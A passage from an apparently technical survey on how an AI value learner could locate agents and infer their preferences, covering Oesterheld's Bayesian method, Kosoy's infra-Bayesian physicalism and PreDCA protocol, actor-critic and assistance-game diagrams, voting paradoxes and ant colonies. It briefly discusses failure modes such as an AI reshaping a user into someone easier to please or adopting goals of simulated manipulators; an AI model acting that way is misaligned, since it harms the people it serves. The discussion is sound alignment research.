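Oesterheld accepts that the priors are ultimately subjective. P(str | u) also depends on what counts as a rational choice, which philosophers dispute. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, while evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Choosers who follow different theories may pick different structures.

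MacDermott and colleagues note that Oesterheld doesn't consider any specific model of behaviour, and their own work shows why this matters. Suppose a mouse always goes to the cheese, with a utility of +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The usual exp(utility) rule gives each of the mouse's choices a probability of 0.88. Doubling both utilities leaves the mouse's preferences unchanged but raises this probability to 0.98. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by adjusting the level of randomness separately for each utility function. With the unadjusted rule, Oesterheld's method would favour the doubled function, which would also count twice as much in the total. Oesterheld concedes that his approach doesn't solve the old problem of comparing different individuals' utilities, although restricting all utilities to a range such as 0 to 1 might help.

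Nobody can compute the total, even for a simulated automaton, because it covers every structure and every possible utility function. Using it in the real world would also require complete information about every particle. The total may be infinite or depend on the order of its terms. Oesterheld therefore suggests subtracting one history's series from the other's, term by term, and checking whether the result is positive. If this doesn't work either, he would call the two histories incomparable or roughly equally good.

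He also warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and that this is hard to check because nobody can compute the total. But some very small cases can be worked out by hand, and they suggest the danger is real.

### Do non-agents drop out?

In the three-cell example, each of the seven less suitable structures keeps a 6% probability of having the goal, so five of them together carry almost as much weight as the most suitable one. A structure that both choosers were equally likely to pick would keep the full prior of 10%. In a world with very many such structures, the total would mostly reflect prior assumptions about their goals.

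Orderly things cause a different problem. Orseau and colleagues could classify a triangle that runs in circles as a device, because a simple rule explains its path. In Oesterheld's method, the only alternative to having a goal is that someone chose the structure at random, so any order counts as evidence of a goal. Suppose 20 cells are all on. A random chooser would produce this about once in a million tries. If the goal "as many cells on as possible" has a prior of 1 in 1,000, and a chooser with that goal would pick this structure half the time, the odds in favour of the goal over "don't care" are about 580 to 1. A crystal might look like an agent for the same reason.

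Oesterheld mentions a variation that could help, in which a structure can have several utility functions at once, as a patient can have several diseases. P(str) could then be chosen more freely, for example to reflect how often nature produces such a pattern. This would make crystals weaker evidence of preferences, but someone would have to supply the frequencies.

Every structure also fits some goal perfectly, such as the goal that these cells should be in exactly these states. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* proves a related result about systems with inputs and outputs. Any policy without randomness is the only optimal policy for some combination of goal and environment. The paper therefore questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle.

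Oesterheld expects the prior to deal with such tailor-made goals, because they are complicated. But suppose each goal has a prior of 2 to the power of minus its description length in bits. Describing k on-off cells without any pattern takes about k bits, and the rest of the goal takes another c bits. A chooser with this goal is certain to pick the structure, while a random chooser picks it with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The odds of the goal against "don't care" are then:

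(2⁻ᵏ · 2⁻ᶜ × 1) : (0.9 × 2⁻ᵏ) = 2⁻ᶜ : 0.9

The size of the structure cancels out because the perfect fit offsets the complexity of the description. If c is 10, the odds are still about 1 to 920 that any given shapeless lump has the goal of being exactly as it is. This goal does little harm by itself, since any history that contains the lump satisfies it. But describing the goal that a stone stay as it is for another hour takes only a few more bits, and breaking the stone would frustrate that goal.

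The pseudonymous writer niplav (2023) objects to any purely behavioural account of preferences on similar grounds. On such an account, every physical system has preferences, and a system in equilibrium seems to have satisfied them, which niplav considers nonsensical. Tomasik would give even a thermostat's "preference" a tiny weight, but would rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds. He considers whether microscopic processes might still dominate because there are so many of them, and replies that a digital thermostat is much more complex than a chemical bond and may deserve more weight for that reason. Oesterheld's formula gives no extra weight for complexity, since the probabilities for each structure add up to 1, whether it is a human body or two atoms.

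Even the "don't care" function isn't always neutral. It gives every history the same value, but someone has to choose that value. Suppose it is 0.5, on a scale where achieving the goal is worth 1 and failing is worth 0. If the goal in the three-cell example is out of reach, the most suitable structure has a welfare of 0.69 × 0.5 = 0.35, and any other structure has a welfare of 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.47. Rearranging the agent's cells so that it no longer looks like an agent would therefore increase total welfare. If "don't care" is worth 0, the rearrangement doesn't change the total.

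### One organism, many candidates

A world of ten cells has 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty sets of cells. If an organism occupies three of the cells, 896 of these sets include at least part of it, and 128 include all of it. Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, describes the same problem with his own body. His body is one system, his body plus a cubic centimetre of air in front of his forehead is another, and there are astronomically many others. Counting every set would also mean counting half of his brain and half the brain of someone on the other side of the planet as a single system.

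Tomasik thinks that the versions with extra air should either merge into one or count for much less. Bayes' rule does neither. If we add one cell to the three-cell structure, and the chooser with the goal doesn't care whether that cell is on or off, that chooser's probability of picking the enlarged structure falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The random chooser's probability falls from 1/8 to 1/16. Both halve, so the probability of the goal is still 0.31. If none of the other seven cells matters to the goal, all 128 sets that contain the organism get the same result, and the organism's goal receives a total weight of about 39 instead of 0.31.

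This duplication matters more because it would weight agents unequally. Only 32 sets contain the whole of a five-cell organism, so it would count a quarter as much as the three-cell one. If a set can leave out a few of an organism's cells without losing the evidence for its goal, larger organisms gain duplicates too, and the bias might favor them instead. In an infinite world, each organism belongs to infinitely many sets at every moment. Two organisms with opposite interests would then add infinitely many positive and negative terms to the sum, and the order of those terms could decide which organism prevailed.

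Tomasik considers several repairs but finds none especially promising. Counting only connected sets would exclude the pair of half-brains but not the body with extra air. Another option is to describe in advance the processes that matter and count only the smallest set of parts that carries out each one. That would exclude the air, but a complete list of processes might be almost as long as the list of sets, and a short one could leave out unfamiliar minds. For now, he picks out the most obvious individuals at each obvious level of organisation, and a value learner that did this would be locating agents before inferring their values.

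Oesterheld's later paper, *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, proposes inferring what an organism believes from the algorithm it carries out instead of from its complete physical state, which he found contains far more information than the organism can use. He thought this might work better for preferences too. It could also reduce the overlap, because adding some air to a body doesn't obviously change the algorithm. But Oesterheld notes that it is difficult to say which computation a physical system is performing.

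Some overlapping candidates differ too much to be near-duplicates. In the earlier example of the drifting car, the driver, the lane-keeping software, and the driver and car together had preferences of 0.85, 1.61 and 2.94 for staying in lane. Oesterheld's method adds up the preferences of such candidates instead of choosing between them. As a rough illustration, a simple sum gives 5.4 for staying in lane but only 2.8 for the faster route, because the software has no preference about routes. The total therefore ranks staying in lane first, although the driver alone would rank the faster route first. This is partly because the total counts her twice, once alone and once with the car.

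### What the priors have to do

Inferring location and values together lets evidence about goals affect which parts of the world count as agents. A candidate doesn't need labelled inputs and outputs or a boundary that persists over time, and it can be unlike any known animal or have widely scattered parts. The method's assumptions are also explicit and the same for every candidate, so they are easier to criticise than a researcher's unstated choice of boundary.

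But those assumptions largely replace the step of locating the agent. Someone must decide how probable it is that a structure has no goal, how a rational chooser behaves, what value to assign to indifference and how much weight to give overlapping sets. In ordinary Bayesian inference, a long series of observations can outweigh a poor prior. Oesterheld's method evaluates each structure separately, so seeing a million goalless structures doesn't change the prior for the next one. Evaluating a body again with a little of the surrounding air included doesn't provide new evidence either.

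The imagined chooser also makes it unclear whose goal the method has found. Someone who wanted to keep birds off a field might well choose a scarecrow, so the method gives the farmer's goal some weight as the scarecrow's own, and each additional scarecrow adds more. A mouse would likewise suit a chooser who wanted more copies of mouse genes. niplav points out that even if evolution resembles an agent, we wouldn't feel obliged to spend much of our wealth on copying and storing DNA. A value learner could attribute evolution's apparent goal to every living thing unless its priors favoured the goals that animals themselves have.

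The method can avoid locating anyone only because its total includes everyone. A learner that has to help one particular patient must still work out which structures are that patient from one moment to the next. Oesterheld's probabilities describe the preferences each structure may have, but they don't show which structures belong to the same person.

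## Can a value learner look for programs instead of places?

A person's body replaces much of its matter over the years, but she keeps reacting to the world in recognisable ways. A learner could look for the pattern of her reactions and ignore which atoms produce it. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has developed this idea into a theory in which an agent is a program that exists wherever the universe runs it. Kosoy and Appel set out the mathematics in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. They wanted an AI to be able to find itself in an impartial description of the world, but a value learner could use the same method to find other agents.

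Looking for programs would avoid some of the trouble that comes from weighing every physical structure. A body presumably runs the same program with or without a little air in front of its forehead, so the learner would count the two structures once. A grasshopper's program stays the same whichever way it hops. A program also has inputs and outputs by definition, while a region of space does not. But the learner still has to work out which programs the universe is running.

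### Would the world look different?

Kosoy gives an informal test in Filan's interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The universe is running a program if the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. Suppose someone types 7 × 9 into a calculator and the display shows 63. If the answer were 64, the display would show 64, so the universe is running that multiplication. If nothing has ever multiplied two particular 40-digit numbers, the world would look the same whatever their product was, so the universe is not running that multiplication.

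The test can also give a probability. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1 and might control a lamp. A learner expects the lamp to be on with probability 90% if the output is 0, and 30% if it is 1. The two predictions overlap by 40%, because "on" has a probability of at least 30% either way and "off" at least 10%. Kosoy and Appel prove that, in such simple cases, the overlap is an upper limit on the probability that the program isn't running, so this program is running with a probability of at least 60%. If the predictions didn't overlap at all, the program would certainly be running.

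An agent's program takes everything the agent has observed so far as input and returns the next action. Kosoy gives the example of an AI checking whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The AI tests whether the world would look different if its program, given a red room as input, lifted the left hand instead of the right. If so, the universe is running the program with that input, and the AI should expect to see the room. The AI therefore doesn't need a separate rule for identifying its own camera.

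A value learner could apply the same test to a program that describes how a particular person reacts. Such a program would also give the learner more information than the records used in inverse reinforcement learning, because it specifies what the person would do in all the situations she has never met, which the records don't cover.

### What the bridge transform does

The *bridge transform* formalizes the test. It starts from a hypothesis with two parts. The physical part describes everything that happens in the universe, from nobody's point of view. The computational part lists an output for every program under consideration. Some lists contain errors, such as 7 × 9 = 42. The hypothesis also connects the two parts, for example by specifying that the number on the calculator's display matches the output on the list.

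For each way the physical world could be, the transform finds which lists the physical facts leave open. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) illustrates this with the same multiplication. If every open list has 7 × 9 = 63, the universe has computed the answer somewhere. If one open list has 16 and another has 42, nothing physical can depend on the answer, so nobody has ever worked it out on a calculator or in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

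A set of lists counts as open only if the learner can swap one for another, keep the physical facts the same, and still have a combination that the hypothesis allows. Suppose a lamp is red whenever a program outputs 0 and green whenever it outputs 1. If the lamp is red, swapping the 0 for a 1 gives a combination that the hypothesis forbids, so only 0 remains open and the program is running. If the lamp would be red whichever number the program output, the swap is allowed and both outputs can stay open.

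The theory takes the rest of its name from *infra-Bayesianism*, Kosoy and Appel's earlier approach to uncertainty. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions, rather than the single one an ordinary Bayesian agent has, and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case. This lets it leave some questions completely open, which is useful because no learner can hold a complete model of a universe that contains it.

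### Scoring a program as an agent

The universe runs calculators and thermostats as well as people, so a value learner needs to know which programs are agents. Kosoy and Appel measure how good a program is at pursuing a utility function U by comparing it with other policies:

g = −log₂(share of policies that do at least as well by U)

The score then subtracts the description length of the utility function, ℓ(U), in bits:

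score = g − ℓ(U)

In an invented example, a driver passes ten junctions on her way home and turns left or right at each, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible routes. She takes the fastest. Each route is a policy, and all policies have equal weight. Only one policy in 1,024 gets her home that quickly, so g is 10 bits. If the goal "get home as fast as possible" takes 6 bits to describe, the score is 10 − 6 = 4. The table compares this with two other goals, assuming that "take exactly these turns" needs 10 bits to list the turns and 2 for the rest.

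| Goal | Share of routes that do at least as well | g | ℓ(U) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get home as fast as possible | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Take exactly these ten turns | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Get home as slowly as possible | All | 0 | 6 | −6 |

In Kosoy's proposal, the probability of each utility function is proportional to 2 to the power of its score. Wanting to get home fast is therefore 2⁶ = 64 times as probable as wanting to take exactly those turns.

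The same subtraction handles inanimate objects. A table perfectly achieves the goal of being exactly that table, and almost nothing else would do as well. If specifying the table takes a billion bits, g is about a billion. But the goal has to contain the whole specification, plus a few bits to turn it into a goal, so the score is slightly below zero. Oesterheld's method gives such tailor-made goals a small probability, whereas a learner using this score can require it to be positive.

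The score also rules out the goal of getting home slowly, which would fit the driver's behaviour if the driver were very bad at pursuing it (Armstrong and Mindermann's minus-sign problem). Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, disagrees with their conclusion that behaviour alone can't reveal a utility function. But the score relies on the assumption that an agent is better than most policies at getting what it wants, which is reasonable but is also the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann call normative.

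The score can favor the wrong goal when a person makes mistakes. If the driver had taken the 128th-fastest route, one policy in eight would have done at least as well. For the goal of getting home fast, g would then be 3 and the score would be −3, lower than the −2 for the goal of taking exactly those turns. More trips from different starting points would normally correct this, because listing all the turns would take more bits with each trip, while the description of the real goal would stay the same length.

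### Which policies to compare with

The equal weights in the example can't be right in general, because they would give Dennett's lectern a far higher score than the driver. Suppose the lectern could either stay or move at each of 1,000 moments, and it always stays. With equal weights, one policy in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ does as well at staying put, so g is 1,000. Subtracting perhaps 10 bits for describing the goal leaves a score of 990.

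Equal weights would distort the results for people too. A person who sometimes errs pursues comfort or money imperfectly, but she perfectly pursues the goal of acting exactly as she does. Over a long enough life, that goal would get the highest score if the description of how she acts were much shorter than a list of everything she did.

Kosoy and Appel suggest giving simpler policies more weight. If "always stay" takes 8 bits to describe and has a weight of 2⁻⁸, policies that stay put have at least 1/256 of the total weight. The lectern's g is then at most 8 and its score at most −2. The goal of acting exactly as a certain person acts also fails, because it has to contain a description of how that person acts, and g can't be much more than the length of that description.

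But the same limit applies to capable agents. A program that finds the best move in chess by trying every continuation might be very short, in which case its g can't be high, however well it plays. A reader raised this problem in a comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, where Kosoy proposes a newer measure, the algorithmic descriptive agency measure (ADAM). ADAM is based on finding the combination of goal and prior beliefs under which a policy makes most sense, with a penalty for contrived combinations. Like g, it can't exceed the policy's description length by more than a constant. Kosoy interprets it as roughly the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.

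She replied that she knew about the problem and regarded this version of ADAM as a toy model. A realistic version would also take computing time into account, as Orseau and colleagues suggested for devices, so a short program that runs for an extremely long time would no longer count as simple.

A high score may still leave the utility function uncertain. Kosoy had conjectured that if a policy is perfectly optimal for two utility functions, the two must be equivalent in a certain sense. Another reader raised the case of a go program whose winning strategy would presumably stay the same if some weird position had a utility of −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated. One can set the correct utility function to zero for everything that follows an action the agent never takes, and the agent's behaviour will still be optimal. This matters for a value learner more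 capable than the person it serves, since it may be able to bring about outcomes that her own choices never came close to producing.

### From programs to the people who built the AI

Kosoy's protocol for using these tools is called PreDCA, which stands for precursor detection, classification and assistance. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI finds the programs that are running and scores them as agents. It then looks for its *precursors*, the agents that could have stopped the AI's own program from running by following some other policy.

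The person who switched the AI on is a precursor, but so is anyone who could have cut the power, and perhaps a cat that could have chewed through the cable. The AI therefore has to distinguish humans, whom it should help, from animals and earlier AI systems, which it can ignore. If a hypothesis contains any other kind of precursor, the AI discards the whole hypothesis. Kosoy is concerned that the AI might come to believe it was living in a simulation run by beings who wanted to manipulate it, and adopt their goals as those of its makers.

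The AI then infers the utility functions of the remaining precursors and acts on a combination of them. To help one user, it can look for the nearest precursor, the one with the closest causal connection to the AI. A user who sits in front of the screen sees every character the AI produces, and the AI uses a camera to see much of what she does. One way to measure this connection is to imagine one program acting at random and ask how much the other program's observations would reveal about those actions.

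PreDCA considers the user only as she was before the AI existed. If the AI tried to satisfy whatever preferences she had later, it could succeed by changing her into someone easier to please. It can't change the preferences she had before it was switched on, so it doesn't have this incentive to manipulate her. Because the AI treats her as a program, it still has access to her whole policy, including how she would have reacted to situations that hadn't yet arisen. That policy might include changing her mind after hearing a good argument, although it is unclear whether a single utility function could capture this.

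### Gaps in the protocol

The definition of a precursor fails when a hypothesis implies with certainty that a woman built the AI. In that case, "she didn't build it" contradicts the hypothesis, so the calculation can't be done and the definition would miss the most obvious precursor.

Kosoy has suggested several answers. One is that hypotheses of this kind may be so complicated that they carry little weight. Another is that the AI could examine vaguer versions of each hypothesis, some of which would leave open whether the woman built the AI. A later idea is to apply the bridge transform twice to show which programs affect whether other programs run. She still listed possible holes in the definition among her main concerns, and thought only further mathematical work could settle the matter.

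She also had no concrete plan for the classifier, and expected it to need knowledge from outside computer science. It might use an agent's g, the agent's available computing power, and a rough model of the human brain. Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, doubts that a model of human thinking would help much, because it would have to be very precise. The AI must search through a vast range of hypotheses, and some of the manipulators in them could closely resemble humans.

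Kosoy hopes to make this filter unnecessary. She conjectures that two agents will reach similar conclusions about the universe if they reason as her theory describes, start with similar beliefs and share most of their evidence. A simulation detailed enough to fool the AI would also have to contain the user, since the AI watches her closely. The user should then find the simulation about as plausible as the AI does, and the AI would still identify her as the user. Nobody has proved this, and Kosoy isn't sure that humans reason in the required way. She also notes that the argument would be circular if it turns out to require the two agents to have similar utility functions already.

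Soto also objects that the test for running programs finds the programs whose outputs the universe contains information about, whether or not the universe runs them. Suppose one program looks for a contradiction in a formal system, and another tries to show that the system has none. They can't both succeed. If a computer runs only the first program, a different result from the second would still imply a different result on this computer, so the test counts both as running.

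Soto reports that Kosoy had acknowledged this point herself. It seems to follow from the theory rather than from a mistake in the definition, and Soto doubts that anyone could remove it without substantially changing the theory. Ogren later proved a related result. If computation B has two possible results, and computation A runs only when B gives a particular one, then B must count as running too. Ogren treats this breadth as part of the theory, under which a computation exists if the universe contains it anywhere and in any form.

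Suppose a machine could predict exactly how a dead woman would have answered any question. The test might count her program as running whenever the machine made a prediction. This wouldn't distort a value learner's estimate of what she wanted, and might even improve it. But it would be a problem if the learner used the test to decide who exists now and has preferences to satisfy. Rough predictions wouldn't make the test count her program as running. As Ogren points out, someone can know that an experience would be unpleasant without working out every detail of how a brain would respond to it.

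### Preferences that the theory could not represent

The original bridge transform could show that a program was running, but never that it wasn't. Kosoy and Appel intended this, because a closer look at the world might always reveal some small detail that depended on another program. But their agents plan for the worst case. If an agent preferred that a certain program not run, the worst case would always include that program, whatever the agent did, so the preference couldn't affect its choices.

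The theory could therefore represent only preferences under which running more programs never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the *monotonicity principle*. It implies that an agent that cares only about its own experiences must consider death the worst possible outcome. They admit that human preferences seem different, since people can imagine worlds worse than nothing. A value learner built on this theory could not recognise that someone wanted fewer miserable lives, though it could recognise that she wanted more happy ones.

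They considered four explanations, beginning with the one they found most plausible:

- Humans may not be the kind of agent that the theory describes.
- The formalism may be wrong.
- People may never be certain that death is the end, so even someone who fears nothing more than ceasing to exist could rank death above other outcomes.
- The principle may be correct, however odd it seems.

Kosoy wrote in 2023 that an AI might ignore the user's wish that certain programs not run. She thought this might not matter much in practice, because the AI would have no strong incentive to run them.

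Ogren presents a revised transform and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. Roughly, the new version keeps, of the possibilities the original allowed, only those in which no more programs run than the hypothesis requires. A learner can then conclude that a program isn't running, and can represent a preference that it not run.

Kosoy and Appel mentioned a very similar solution in their original article. They considered it an easy fix but expected it to interfere with learning, because extra information would no longer always narrow down the possibilities. Ogren confirms that the revised transform loses this property, and gives an example with one physical state and two possible lists of outputs. When a hypothesis allows every combination, and so expresses complete ignorance, the revised transform yields the firm conclusion that physics and computation have no connection. If the hypothesis then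 rules out one of the lists, the transform yields the equally firm conclusion that the programs are running. The original transform would have left both conclusions open in the first case.

Ogren considers the monotonicity problem solved, and Kosoy has added a note to her 2023 article calling the solution seemingly satisfactory. The revised theory doesn't yet include an account of how agents learn, which Ogren calls its biggest hole. It is therefore too early to say whether the lost property will cause the trouble that Kosoy and Appel expected.

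### The latest version

Kosoy's 2023 article gives a fuller version of the protocol, called Physicalist Superimitation, which she later renamed Computational Superimitation. "Superimitation" means pursuing the same goals as someone else, but much more effectively. For each hypothesis, the AI identifies all the agents and then the user, and discards the hypothesis if it finds no user or more than one. It then infers the user's utility function and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses. In an optional step, the AI also infers each possible user's beliefs and works out a bargain between these users.

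The specification is still informal, and Kosoy describes a long route from it to toy models and eventually realistic ones. She calls the protocol one candidate approach in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for her research group. The proposal lists the group's main topics as how learners exploit structure in the world, how agents reason about their own thinking, and how several agents interact.

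The 2023 article also discusses where a person's boundaries lie. Her inputs could be the light that reaches her retinas and her outputs the contractions of her muscles. Both could instead be electrical signals at the surface of her brain, or of only her cortex, and her inner monologue might count as well. Each choice defines a different program, and the universe runs all of them. Kosoy expects the bridge transform and a measure like ADAM to pick out the agents among them, but writes that she doesn't know which inputs and outputs this would give for humans. She suspects that they would include some of a person's inner mental life.

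The drifting car poses the same problem on a larger scale. The car would move differently if the driver's program, the lane-keeping software, or the program that the two carry out together had a different output, so all three pass the test for running. An AI that talked with the driver at home would have its closest connection with her, but one built into the dashboard that learned about her mainly from how the car moved might identify the driver and software together as its user.

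## What happens when the agent is spread over many parts?

An AI that takes a driver and her lane-keeping software for a single user is treating two systems as parts of one agent. Grouping systems this way isn't always a mistake. For example, Kenton and colleagues discuss a common kind of learning program that we can correctly describe as either one agent or two.

### One learner or two

An *actor-critic* program has two parts. The critic forecasts how much reward each action would bring, and the actor uses these forecasts to choose an action. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward. If R is the actual reward and Y is the forecast for the chosen action, the actor's utility is Y, which rises with the forecast. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², which is highest when the forecast matches the actual reward.

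Suppose pressing a red button earns 3 points and pressing a green one earns 5. The critic forecasts 3 and 5, and the actor presses green. If an experimenter swaps the rewards, the critic revises its forecasts and the actor switches to red. But if the experimenter swaps the rewards while holding the forecasts fixed, the actor keeps pressing green, so it responds only to the critic. The procedure for discovering agents by experiment therefore finds two decisions with separate utilities, and counts two agents.

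Neither agent values points for their own sake. The critic gets its maximum utility of 0 from any accurate forecast, whether of 3 points or 5. The actor's utility would rise if the critic forecast a million points, even if they never arrived. But the program as a whole is trying to earn points. A diagram that leaves out the forecasts and keeps only the action, the state and the reward has a single agent, which tries to influence both the state and the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard the two diagrams as accurate descriptions of the same program at different levels of detail.

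Kenton and colleagues also discuss a plausible but incorrect diagram that treats the critic as an agent and the actor as ordinary machinery. The state and the reward don't lie on the path from the critic's decision to its utility, so the standard single-agent analysis implies that the program isn't trying to influence either of them. An engineer who relied on this diagram could overlook the program's main goal. The correct diagram, which has two agents, avoids this error, but using it requires a way to analyse what several agents jointly try to influence, which Kenton and colleagues leave for others to develop. A value learner that studied only the parts would have the same difficulty. It would find that one agent wants accurate forecasts and another wants high ones, but it wouldn't find an agent that wants reward.

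### When a helper merges with the person it helps

Kenton and colleagues' procedure can also find too few agents. In an *assistance game*, a human and a robot take turns acting, and both have the same utility function. Only the human knows what she wants, so the robot has to infer it from what she does. Researchers devised the game to model how a machine could learn someone's values while helping them, but the procedure treats the two players as one agent.

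The procedure assigns everything connected by terminal arrows to the same agent. In the assistance game, these arrows run from the shared utility to all of the human's and robot's decisions, so the procedure treats the human and robot as one agent. The mistake comes from assuming that separate agents never share a utility. Kenton and colleagues believe the arrows themselves are correct.

They suggest that a condition called *sufficient recall* might repair the procedure. An agent has sufficient recall if there are no loops among its own decision rules. Suppose the human wants either tea or coffee and can only raise her left or right hand, after which the robot brings a drink. Her best rule for signalling and the robot's best rule for interpreting signals depend on each other, which creates a loop. The merged human and robot would therefore fail the condition, which suggests splitting them.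 If she fetched the drink herself, there would be no such loop, because she would already know what she wanted and her choice of drink wouldn't depend on her rule for raising her hand.

Kenton and colleagues leave the details to future work, and the condition could put an agent's boundaries in strange places. Someone who writes herself a note and later forgets what she meant has the same loop between writing and reading, so the condition might count her as two agents. A robot that knew everything the human knew would create no loop, so the condition might still count the two as one agent.

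In the idealised game, treating the human and robot as one agent doesn't distort the inferred values, because both players have the same utility function by definition. A real robot acts on an estimate of what the human wants. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its user prefers coffee, so it brings her coffee. A learner that treats the two as one agent will count this as the user's choice. If it assumes that the agent is three times as likely to choose its preferred drink as the other one, its confidence that she prefers coffee rises from 60% to 82% after one delivery and 93% after two, even though she has done nothing and may want tea. If the robot is itself the learner, it is using its own guesses as evidence of her preferences.

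### A group can lack the values its members have

Treating several people as one agent can also leave the learner with no coherent values to infer. Suppose the three members of a committee have these preferences, from best to worst:

- Ann: A, B, C
- Ben: B, C, A
- Cara: C, A, B

Ann and Cara prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cara prefer C to A. The committee's majority preferences are therefore circular. No utility function can represent them, because it would have to rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after Nicolas de Condorcet, one of the 18th-century pioneers of the study of collective decisions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

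A value learner might not detect the problem. If it applies the usual exp(utility) rule to the three votes, the best fit gives all three options the same utility. It would infer that the committee is indifferent, even though every vote is predictable and every member has a clear preference.

A learner that saw only final decisions could make a different mistake. If the chair always puts A against B first and then the winner against C, the committee will always choose C. The learner would infer a strong preference for C, although two of the three members prefer B to C. If the chair had started with B against C and then put the winner against A, the committee would have chosen A.

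The learner could add up the members' utilities, which always gives a utility function for the group. But the committee's votes don't show how to compare Ann's utilities with Ben's, so the learner would have to supply that comparison itself.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows that a group's beliefs can be inconsistent in a similar way. In one example, employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each employee favours this only if they think the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

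| Employee | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee's judgments are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the three reasons for the sacrifice, while all of them reject the sacrifice itself. List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can turn every possible combination of rational individual judgments into complete and consistent group judgments if it gives each member an equal say and decides every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

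Real groups avoid this problem by giving up one of these conditions. For example, the employees could vote only on the three reasons and derive the conclusion from the results. The company would then have a consistent position, but it would give up a pay rise that every employee wanted to keep. A value learner that served the company's judgment would be acting against the wishes of every employee.

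Some philosophers argue that such groups are agents in their own right, because their attitudes can differ from those of every member. Others reply that this overlooks how members manipulate the vote. Employee 1, who opposes the sacrifice, could vote that the danger isn't serious while believing that it is. The sacrifice would then fail, and the company's official view would be that the danger isn't serious, even though only one of the three employees believes this. A learner would need to understand the members to interpret the vote.

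### A group can be more consistent than its members

Ant colonies show that a group can also have more coherent preferences than its parts. In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) gave *Temnothorax* ants a difficult choice between two nest sites. An unattractive third site, the decoy, shouldn't have affected which of the two the ants preferred. It changed the preferences of isolated ants but not those of whole colonies.

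A later experiment tested whether any ant needs to compare the nests. In *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014) attached radio tags to the workers of six colonies and gave each colony two new nests. One was dark, which these ants like, and the other was light. Until the colony had begun to move, automatic doors kept any ant that had entered one nest out of the other. In a control trial, the same colonies could visit both nests freely.

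When the new nests were 45 centimetres apart, all three colonies chose the dark one, with or without the restriction. The other three colonies had nests 10 centimetres apart. Under the restriction, one of them chose the dark nest and two split up, while all three split up in the control trial. The median time before ants began carrying nestmates to a new home was 38 minutes in both conditions. Robinson and colleagues think the doors contributed to the splitting. The doors made ants wait outside for seven seconds after a nestmate had led them to a nest, and when another nest was nearby, most of these ants went into that one instead.

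The results fit a simple rule that requires no comparisons. If a nest meets an ant's own standard, the ant accepts it and recruits others to it. Otherwise, the ant keeps searching. Once enough ants have gathered in one nest, the colony moves there. Six colonies is a small sample, but the experiment shows that a colony can choose the better nest when no ant has seen both before the move begins.

A group's preferences may not be consistent. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, modelled groups whose members attract others to the option they have chosen. The best strength for this attraction depends on the number of options, so adding an option can change the group's preference. A colony might therefore look rational in one experiment and irrational in another, even though its ants follow the same rules in both.

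A value learner would infer a more consistent utility function from Sasaki and Pratt's colonies than from their isolated ants. This is a good reason to treat the colony as the agent when predicting where it will live, but it isn't enough to show whose preferences the learner should act on.

### Agents made of agents

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that existing mathematics deals poorly with agents made up of other agents, such as companies made up of departments and people. He told Filan, in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, that he counts something as an agent when Dennett's intentional stance describes it briefly and efficiently. Several levels can pass this test at once. Game theory works well for agents on the same level, such as two people or two countries. Social choice theory describes how members' preferences combine, but the result is usually something like a contract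 rather than another agent.

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit wants a theory that represents a group and its members with the same kind of mathematical object. The theory should let them have different beliefs and have goals about each other, such as a company wanting its employees to be more loyal. He hasn't found a theory that does all this.

A group can influence its members and so change the preferences that a value learner is trying to infer. Kulveit gives the example of a cult whose members approve of what they do and have utility functions that match the cult's aims, yet seem to have lost some of their own agency. A learner that inferred each member's preferences separately would find the cult's goals in every member. Even if it had drawn the boundary around each person correctly, it would have no way to tell which of that person's goals came from the group.

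A review published with Kulveit's post offers a toy model of when several agents together form another agent. A decision shows intent if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin. Tossing a coin is uniquely best for a player who wants to avoid matching the other and believes that the other can anticipate a definite choice, so both players can show intent by tossing coins. The pair, however, has no opponent to outwit. Its two coins produce four equally likely results, whose average value can't exceed that of the best one. The pair could do at least as well by choosing that best result, so no goal makes tossing both coins its single best choice, and the pair isn't an agent by this definition even though each player is.

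### Cheating in a swarm of AI agents

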